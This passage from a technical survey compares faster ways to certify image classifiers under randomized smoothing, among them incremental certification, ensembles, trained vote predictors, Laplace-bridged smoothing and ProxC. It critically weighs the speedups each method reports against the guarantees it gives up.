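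The advantage also disappears in large samples, because ζ cannot stay below the true disagreement rate. If that rate is 0.3 percent, certification from scratch begins to outperform the incremental method at roughly 8,000 copies. Ugare and colleagues found that, for a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network at σ = 1, the incremental method performed better until the new sample reached about 70 percent of the original sample's size.

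### When the stored bound is close to 1

Subtracting ζ reduces the radius most when L is close to 1, which is also when the vote share is easy to estimate directly. If L is above a threshold γ, the program therefore does not use the stored bound and certifies f′ in the ordinary way, with total failure probability α + α_ζ. Ugare and colleagues set γ to 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 on ImageNet.

This fallback uses the same small number of copies instead of the original 100,000, so the most robust inputs can lose a lot of radius. A stored bound of 0.999 certifies a radius of 3.09σ. If 999 of 1,000 new copies vote for ĉ, the fallback gives 2.39σ, while subtracting a ζ of 0.013 from the stored bound would give 2.20σ.

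### Measured savings

Ugare and colleagues compared how long the two methods took to reach the same average certified radius on 500 images, excluding the original certification that both methods need. In the main comparison, the largest speedup with an original sample of 100,000 was 4.1-fold, from 2.91 hours to 0.71, for a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network at σ = 1 with its weights reduced to 8-bit integers. For a 50-layer ImageNet network, the time fell only from 53.9 hours to 40.6. These times are long partly because the 8-bit networks ran on a CPU rather than a GPU.

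The next table gives average speed-ups for an original sample of 10,000 and new samples of 100 to 1,000. The last column shows how many images had a stored bound above γ.

| Network | σ | 16-bit weights | 5% pruned | 20% pruned | Images above γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110-layer, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.04 | 36% |
| 110-layer, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.83 | 1.23 | 15% |
| 110-layer, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 3.02 | 2.70 | 1.63 | 3% |
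| 50-layer, ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0.87 | 29% |
| 50-layer, ImageNet | 1 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 0.87 | 14% |
| 50-layer, ImageNet | 2 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 1.01 | 4% |

The method saves the most at high noise levels, where fewer images exceed γ and more have vote shares that need many samples to estimate directly. It saves little or nothing after heavy pruning. Removing 20 percent of the ImageNet network's weights raised the average ζ to between 0.07 and 0.09, and the incremental method was then slower than starting from scratch at two of the three noise levels.

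A larger original sample increases the speed-up from incremental certification at high noise. For a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network with 8-bit weights, raising the original sample from 10,000 to 1,000,000 increased the speed-up from 2.65 to 5.85 at σ = 1, but reduced it from 1.30 to 1.15 at σ = 0.25. Incremental certification is therefore best suited to screening many lightly compressed networks at high noise. A developer who needs the largest possible radius for the final network still has to draw a full sample.

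### Checking fast votes against slow ones

Ugare and colleagues point out that the original network f can also be the 8-bit network, with f′ the full-precision one. A user could therefore take most of the votes with the fast 8-bit network and run the slow full-precision one only to count disagreements.

*Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (Gao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea within a single model. A deep equilibrium model repeats one layer until its output stops changing, which makes every forward pass slow. Ordinary certification took 12.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 88.3 seconds per ImageNet image. Gao and colleagues start each calculation from the result for an earlier noisy copy of the image, so the layer needs far fewer repetitions.

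The votes are then no longer independent. With no repetitions, every copy would inherit the first result. To correct for this, the program reruns a small random subset with the full calculation and computes an upper bound on the share of fast votes for ĉ that the full calculation would change. It removes that share from the count before computing L. If 9,500 of 10,000 fast votes go to ĉ and the upper bound is 1 percent, the program counts 9,405. The upper bound and L each use α/2. Certification became up to seven times faster with almost no loss of certified accuracy.

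### Averaging several networks

An ensemble raises p_A itself rather than estimating it with less computation. Horváth and colleagues train several networks with the same architecture and method but different random seeds, average their raw outputs on each noisy copy, and return the class with the highest average. The theorem applies to the ensemble as a single base classifier, so CERTIFY needs no changes.

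Noise changes a network's vote when it wipes out the top class's lead over a rival. Different networks respond somewhat differently to the same noise, so averaging cancels part of the variation in this lead. If the leads of any two networks have correlation ρ, averaging k networks multiplies the variance by

(1 + ρ(k − 1))/k,

which approaches ρ as k grows. With two classes and a normally distributed lead, the supported radius is σ times the mean lead divided by its standard deviation. For ρ = 0.5, three networks would increase the radius by 22 percent and ten by 35 percent, and no number could increase it by more than 41 percent. If the average lead is negative, the same calculation makes the ensemble wrong more consistently.

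This matches the measurements, where three to five networks gave most of the benefit. The gain also depends on how stable each network already is. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, ensembling ten 110-layer networks raised the average certified radius by 21 percent after ordinary noise training, 7 percent after training that rewards consistent predictions under noise, and 3 percent after adversarial training.

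Each vote of a k-network ensemble takes k forward passes. In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) report that one network took 33 seconds to process 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and their five-network ensembles took 162 to 171 seconds. A fair comparison therefore gives a single network k times as many copies to vote on. Horváth and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The last four columns give certified accuracy.

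| Training | Networks | Noisy copies | Average radius | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.75 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 1 | 100,000 | 0.535 | 42.2% | 22.0% | 6.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary noise | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.552 | 42.2% | 22.4% | 7.0% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary noise | 10 | 100,000 | 0.648 | 49.8% | 29.8% | 9.6% | 0 |
| Consistency | 1 | 100,000 | 0.708 | 48.8% | 36.0% | 16.4% | 0 |
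| Consistency | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.752 | 48.8% | 36.4% | 17.8% | 14.6% |
| Consistency | 10 | 100,000 | 0.756 | 49.4% | 38.6% | 19.8% | 0 |

Extra copies barely help at radii below the largest that 100,000 votes can certify. The ensemble certifies more images at every radius up to 1.75, but only the larger sample certifies any at 2.0. With consistency training, the two approaches give almost the same average radius, so the better choice depends on which radii the user needs.

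An ensemble of small networks can also replace one large network. At σ = 0.25 with ordinary noise training, three 20-layer networks had an average radius of 0.486, compared with 0.450 for one 110-layer network, and took about 60 percent as long to certify. With consistency training, five small networks matched the large one in both radius and certification time.

### Stopping once the first networks agree

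On many noisy copies, the first few networks in the ensemble return the same class. Horváth and colleagues rank the k networks by their accuracy on separate noisy images. For each noisy copy, the program runs the first K networks. If they all return the same class, that class is the vote. Otherwise, the program runs the rest and averages all k outputs.

The certificate remains valid because this rule is itself a base classifier. Its output depends only on the noisy copy, as long as the user fixes the order of the networks and K in advance. The certificate covers the smoothed version of this rule, not of the full ensemble, so the deployed system must use the same rule.

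The table shows the result for ten 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, with consistency training. Cost is relative to one network.

| Networks that must agree | Average radius | Copies decided early | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network used alone | 0.546 | all | 1 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 86% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.581 | 80% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.583 | 74% | 6.3 |
| Always run all 10 | 0.583 | none | 10 |

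Requiring two networks to agree keeps 81 percent of the ensemble's gain with less than a third of its compute, but a small ensemble without this rule can use even less. With 50 networks of 20 layers, the rule gave an average radius of 0.544 and used 7.7 times the compute of one network. Averaging three such networks gave the same radius with three times the compute of one.

Horváth and colleagues also combined early agreement with their staged sampling. For ten networks and K = 5, this made certification at a radius of 0.25 67 times faster than running the full ensemble on 100,000 copies. The ensemble is then faster than one network with a fixed sample, but a single network can use staged sampling too. The last table therefore compares the two with staged sampling for both, using the consistency-trained networks at σ = 0.25. The times are calculated from the reported speed-ups and full running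 times.

| Target radius | Base classifier | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 network | 66.0% | 0.9 s |
| 0.25 | 10 networks | 70.4% | 4.4 s |
| 0.75 | 1 network | 46.4% | 5.5 s |
| 0.75 | 10 networks | 52.0% | 29 s |

The ensemble certifies 4 to 6 percentage points more images and takes about five times as long. At the smaller radius, early agreement adds nothing to the saving from staged sampling, because most of the forward passes go to close images, on which the networks often disagree. At the larger radius, early agreement raises the saving from about 6-fold to 10-fold. The images that need large samples at that radius have nearly unanimous votes, and the first five networks agree on 88 percent of the copies.

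## Replacing test-time sampling with a trained or calibrated substitute

Incremental certification and ensembles still need many noisy copies of each input. Four other methods do most of the sampling in advance or replace it with a calculation. *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) trains a second network to predict the votes. *RRISE* also trains a second network, but corrects its predictions using held-out inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* calculates approximately how noise changes the network's outputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* introduces ProxC, a low-compute test used in place of the certificate, and limits how often this test is wrong.

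| Method | Work for each new input | Guarantee that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | 100 votes for the class, one pass of a second network | None for the radius |
| *RRISE* | One pass of a second network | A limit on the share of inputs whose p_A it overestimates |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | One pass, its derivatives, and random draws that do not involve the network | None for f, because of uncorrected approximations |
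| ProxC | 50 votes for the class, one further pass | A limit on the share of inputs it falsely approves |

### Predicting the votes

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the base classifier f on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 training image and recorded each class's share of the votes. The second network learns to output these shares when it sees the clean image. For a new image, the program takes three steps:

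1. Choose a class ĉ by running PREDICT on 100 noisy copies.
2. Run the second network once. If its top class is not ĉ, abstain.
3. Multiply the predicted share of ĉ by 100,000, and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound and the radius as if the result were a real vote count.

The method takes 18 to 25 milliseconds per image, compared with 11.5 seconds for 100,000 samples. Preparation took 180 to 190 hours of sampling, so the method saves time only after about 58,000 certificates.

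The Clopper–Pearson bound in Step 3 accounts only for random sampling error, but the error in a predicted count comes from the second network.

The certified accuracy is still close to the result from real sampling. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, it is 43.1 percent with the smallest second network and 42.7 percent with real sampling. The individual radii are much less accurate, but their errors largely cancel in the overall accuracy. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the predicted and sampled radii on images where both were above 0.25. Depending on σ and the network, the predicted radius was larger on 19 to 23 percent of all test images, by 0.12 to 0.21 on average, and smaller on 27 to 36 percent.

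The predicted radius is an estimate, not a certificate. It can exceed the sampled radius and still be valid, because sampling deliberately understates the radius, but with 100,000 samples the understatement is only about 0.01 for a typical image in this group, far less than the average error. Bhardwaj and colleagues themselves name the lack of mathematical support as the method's main weakness.

### Correcting the predictions on held-out inputs

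The second network in *RRISE* starts as a copy of f, and training changes only its last layer. The training targets are vote shares from 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The loss is cross-entropy, which is linear in the targets, so random errors in the recorded shares average out. The loss that Bhardwaj and colleagues used lacks this property.

To guard against overestimates, the method subtracts one fixed number, δ, from every predicted top-class probability:

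1. Take M calibration inputs that played no part in training. For each, record the second network's top class and its predicted probability q.
2. Run f on noisy copies of each calibration input, and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound L on the true probability of that class, with failure probability β.
3. Sort the excesses q − L. Set δ to the one at position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up, where γ is the share of inputs allowed to have a larger excess.
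4. For a new input, return the radius σΦ⁻¹(q − δ) if q − δ is above 1/2. Otherwise abstain.

With M = 1,000 and γ = 0.249, δ is the 752nd smallest excess, so at most 248 calibration inputs have a larger one. If the new input comes from the same distribution, its excess is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks, and it exceeds δ with probability at most γ. Since L can also be wrong, q − δ exceeds the true p_A with probability at most β + γ. If q − δ is above 1/2 and does not exceed p_A, g returns the second network's class.

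This probability is an average over inputs. The main comparison sets β + γ to 0.25 to match the α used for ordinary sampling, but the two settings allow different errors. With ordinary sampling, the bound for any given image can be too high in up to a quarter of runs, but with 10,000 votes it is almost never too high by more than 0.01. Under *RRISE*, the bound can be too high by any amount for up to a quarter of images. Rerunning the program does not help, because the second network gives the same answer every time. The paper also calibrates at 10, 5 and 1 percent, which requires a larger δ.

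On four image datasets, the share of images that the method labels correctly and certifies at a radius above zero is within 0.84 percentage points of the share under ordinary sampling. On CIFAR-10 the two shares are 70.3 and 70.9 percent. As with the earlier method, such totals can agree even when individual radii differ. The reported average radius of images whose lower bound is between 0.5 and 0.75 also matches ordinary sampling to two decimal places. This is weak evidence, because at σ = 0.25 all these radii lie between 0 and 0.17. Any method that spreads its images fairly evenly over that range will average about 0.08, the reported value.

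In the paper, the older method, trained with its original loss and given the same calibration, certified 72.8 percent of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 70.9 percent under ordinary sampling. At these settings, ordinary sampling certifies nearly every image whose correct class has a majority of the votes, so the calibration must also allow certification of images whose correct class has no majority, and these must make up most of the extra 1.9 points.

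Preparing the second network for CIFAR-10 takes about 530 million forward passes. If the alternative is 10,000 passes per input, the method saves that many after about 53,000 inputs. The paper also compares it with two adaptive methods that average 5,883 and 7,281 passes per input. It reports break-even points of about 210,000 and 180,000 inputs, but its own formula gives about 90,000 and 73,000. If early stopping needed an average of 500 passes to decide whether a preset radius holds, break-even would take about a million inputs.

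### Calculating the effect of the noise

Laplace-bridged smoothing needs no second network, and its authors present it as a way to certify networks that never saw noise in training. It works in four steps:

1. Run f once on the clean image. Record the features, which are the outputs of the layer before the last, and calculate how they change with each pixel.
2. Assume that the features change linearly with the noise. The network's raw outputs then have an approximately Gaussian distribution, whose mean and covariance follow from a formula. The covariance also includes an allowance for uncertainty in the last layer's weights.
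3. Convert this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of K class probabilities that add up to 1. The conversion is called the Laplace bridge.
4. Draw 100,000 lists, count how often the top class has the highest probability, and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound and a radius from the count.

If raw output k has mean m_k and variance s_k, the Dirichlet parameter for class k is

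a_k = (1/s_k)(1 − 2/K + (e^(m_k)/K²) Σ e^(−m_j)), summed over all classes j.

The random draws in step 4 take little compute because they do not involve the network. The abstract reports a nearly tenfold speedup, and the timings imply slightly more. Certification time per image falls from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that cannot process many copies at once, it falls from 691 to 1.4 seconds for one network.

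The Clopper–Pearson bound covers only the error from drawing a finite number of lists. With unlimited draws, it would approach the top class's probability under the Dirichlet distribution, which can differ from p_A for three reasons:

- The linear approximation requires short noise vectors. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 28.
- The raw outputs are not exactly Gaussian, even in the linear model, because the method multiplies uncertain weights by random noise.
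- The Laplace bridge uses the variance of each raw output but ignores the correlations between them, and it is inexact even when there are none.

The third error alone can make a radius too large. Suppose two classes have independent Gaussian raw outputs with means 1 and −1 and variances of 1. The first class has the higher output with probability 0.92, which supports a radius of 1.41σ. The formula gives Dirichlet parameters of 2.10 and 0.28, which raise that probability to 0.94 and the radius to 1.58σ.

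The paper proves that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one implied by the Gaussian when the covariance is small. However, the proof leaves the size of the error as an unspecified constant, and the algorithm does not reduce the bound to account for it. The proof also starts from the Gaussian, so it does not cover the linear approximation. The robustness theorem cannot be applied to the linear model instead of f either, because it compares one fixed function at two nearby points, and the linear model is different at every image.

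The paper's results suggest that the errors are very large. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 for networks trained without noise.

| Radius | Ordinary sampling | Laplace-bridged smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% | 85.4% |
| 0.25 | 4.8% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 81.1% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 75.2% |

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* presents this gap as an improvement in robustness. But a radius of 0.5 requires a p_A of at least 0.84, and only about 1 percent of images reach that for the correct class. Ordinary sampling misses few of the images that qualify, because 100,000 votes measure p_A to within about half a percentage point. The theorem therefore does not support about 80 of the 81.1 percentage points in the last column. These radii may describe how the network responds to very small noise, but they are not certificates for the smoothed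 classifier.

### Conformal risk control

ProxC checks whether one noisy copy of the input gets a high enough score, instead of estimating p_A. It sets the threshold by conformal risk control, a general method for limiting the average rate of some error.

The method needs a rule with an adjustable threshold λ, and a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as λ rises. It also needs M calibration inputs that are exchangeable with the new one, meaning that every order of the M + 1 inputs is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If κ is the permitted average loss, the user chooses the smallest λ for which

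(1 + total loss on the calibration inputs)/(M + 1) ≤ κ.

The expected loss on the new input is then at most κ. If we also knew the new input's loss, we could choose the smallest λ at which the average loss over all M + 1 inputs is at most κ. This choice would treat every input alike, so each would have an expected loss of at most κ. Because the new loss is unknown, the formula uses its largest possible value, 1, which can only make the threshold stricter.

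In ProxC, the loss is 1 when the test approves an input whose prediction an attacker has changed, and 0 otherwise. The user fixes a radius r and calibrates as follows:

1. Run the ordinary 2,000-pass certificate on each calibration image, and record the label and whether it certifies radius r.
2. Run f on one more noisy copy of each image, and record its score for that label.
3. For each λ, count the images that the certificate did not certify but whose score is above λ.
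4. Choose the smallest λ for which (1 + count)/(M + 1) is at most κ_r = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) − r/σ).

For a new input, the program chooses the label by a vote over 50 noisy copies and approves it if f's score for that label on one more noisy copy is above λ.

Step 3 counts only uncertified images because an attacker cannot change g's class on a certified one. Step 4 uses κ_r because the calibration images are clean, but the new input may be perturbed. The test's approval probability is limited in the same way as a class's vote share, so a perturbation of length r can raise it from p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). This function is concave in p, so its average over many inputs is at most its value at the average p. Therefore, if the average approval probability is at most κ_r on clean inputs, it is at most κ under attack.

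With κ = 0.05, σ = 0.5, r = 0.14 and M = 500, κ_r is 2.7 percent, and the threshold may let through at most 12 uncertified calibration images. At r = 0.75, κ_r falls to 0.08 percent, and even a threshold that lets none through fails the condition unless M is at least about 1,200. The experiments use 200 to 500 calibration images, so the test approves nothing at that radius.

The proof assumes that the label is g's own class, but the program takes the label from 50 votes without an abstention test, which adds an error the proof doesn't include. If a clean image only just qualifies for the certificate, an attacker can make the top two classes almost equally likely. The 50 votes then give the wrong label about half the time, and the extra noisy copy may confirm that label about half the time. Few images are that close to the threshold, so the effect on the average is probably small.

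### What ProxC saves

The next table gives the share of ImageNet inputs certified by a 50-layer network at σ = 0.5, whether or not the label is correct. In the fallback version, the program runs the full certificate on every input that the quick test rejects.

| Radius | Full certificate, 2,000 passes | ProxC, 51 passes | Average passes with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 72.9% | 523 |
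| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 829 |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1,042 |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 1,512 |

At a radius of 0.14, the fallback version certifies 72.4 percent of inputs, 2.3 points more than the full certificate. The quick test accepts these extra inputs, but the full certificate would reject them. The average of 829 passes is based on the quick test rejecting 39.9 percent of inputs. But if it accepts 56.1 percent, it rejects 43.9 percent, and the average rises to about 907.

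A fairer comparison for the 51-pass version is an ordinary certificate computed from a small sample, such as the same 50 label votes. If the user halves α because the votes are reused, 42 of 50 votes are enough to certify a radius of 0.14 at α = 0.001. Interpolating between the certified shares in the table suggests that about 57 percent of inputs would get at least 42 votes. That would match ProxC with one pass fewer, and every certificate would keep its own guarantee.

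The CIFAR-10 results are less favourable to ProxC. The table gives certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 for the same type of network, with a baseline from Bhardwaj and colleagues in the middle column.

| Radius | Ordinary, 1,950 estimation votes | Ordinary, 100 estimation votes | ProxC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53.0% | 44.0% | 27.7% |
| 0.5 | 40.7% | 30.8% | 16.5% |
| 0.75 | 29.6% | 15.3% | none |

A variant called ProxC-A needs only one pass, because it uses a single noisy copy for both the label and the approval. Its calibration needs no certificates; it counts the images whose label changes when noise is added but whose score is still above λ. The guarantee applies to this one-copy prediction, not to g. On attacked CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25, ProxC-A approved 28.8 percent with one pass, while ProxC approved 27.8 percent with 51.

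Another variant, ProxC-H, uses more computation for calibration, drawing 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image. For a vision transformer on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, this raised the certified share from 37.5 to 49.8 percent without adding passes for new inputs.

### A guarantee for each input and a guarantee on average

CERTIFY's α limits the chance of a false claim for each image separately. Conformal risk control limits the average risk over images, calibration sets and noise, so it can meet its limit while failing on the same images every time.

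Suppose 20 of every 1,000 photographs show a scene at night, and f has high confidence on them but is not robust. If ProxC approves all 20 and makes no other mistakes, its overall error rate is 2 percent, well within a limit of 5 percent, even though it is wrong about every night photograph. With CERTIFY at α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates among the 20 is at most 0.02.

ProxC's results on clean CIFAR-10 images show a milder form of this at a radius of 0.12, where κ_r is 2.97 percent.

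| Class | Approved | Approved but not certifiable | As a share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 23.0% | 2.75% | 12.0% |
| Deer | 25.4% | 3.16% | 12.4% |
| Ship | 66.0% | 2.51% | 3.8% |
| Truck | 62.1% | 3.46% | 5.6% |
| All ten classes | 47.0% | 2.80% | 6.0% |

The guarantee limits false approvals as a share of all inputs, but a user who receives an approval needs to know what share of approvals are false. For deer, one approval in eight went to an image that the full certificate would have refused, although an attack would not succeed on every such image. The risk was also concentrated just above the threshold, at 10 to 11 percent for scores between 0.66 and 0.88, compared with 0.1 percent for the highest tenth.

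A separate threshold for each class would limit the risk within that class but would need far more calibration data. At a radius of 0.5, each threshold needs at least 244 images, so the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would need at least 244,000.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, but a user normally has only one. With 500 calibration images at radius 0, the risk averaged 5.00 percent over 500 random sets, with a standard deviation of 0.93 percentage points. A user with one such set therefore has roughly an even chance of exceeding the 5 percent limit. With 5,000 images, the standard deviation fell to 0.45 points.

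### The case for the exchange, and inputs unlike the calibration data

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* argues that thousands of passes per input are wasteful because most inputs are not attacks, while representative unlabelled examples are often easy to collect. A small, controlled error rate may be acceptable when auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness, or deciding which inputs need the full certificate, for example. The argument is most convincing for audits, where the goal is to assess the whole collection and a few wrong approvals do little harm, and less convincing for a login system or a vehicle, where each decision matters separately.

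The exchange also depends on future clean inputs resembling the calibration data. If a camera moves to a darker street and half of its photographs now show night scenes, the error rate in the earlier example rises from 2 to 50 percent, even though the network and threshold are unchanged. An ordinary certificate remains valid after such a shift because it does not depend on where the input came from, though it abstains more often if the votes are less decisive at night.

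An attacker can cause the same problem deliberately. The guarantee covers any perturbation within r, but assumes that the original input is typical. An attacker who can choose the original inputs could submit night photographs every time. They could also submit the same image repeatedly. Because ProxC draws new noise each time, an image with a 10 percent chance of a false approval would probably get one within seven attempts.

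*RRISE* depends on the same assumption, and both papers suggest recalibrating when the inputs change. For ProxC, this means running the full certificate on a few hundred recent inputs, which takes about a million passes for 500 inputs. Someone first has to notice the change, and the approvals issued before then have no valid error limit. The recent inputs must also be clean, which is hard to ensure for a system that needs certificates because its operators expect attacks.
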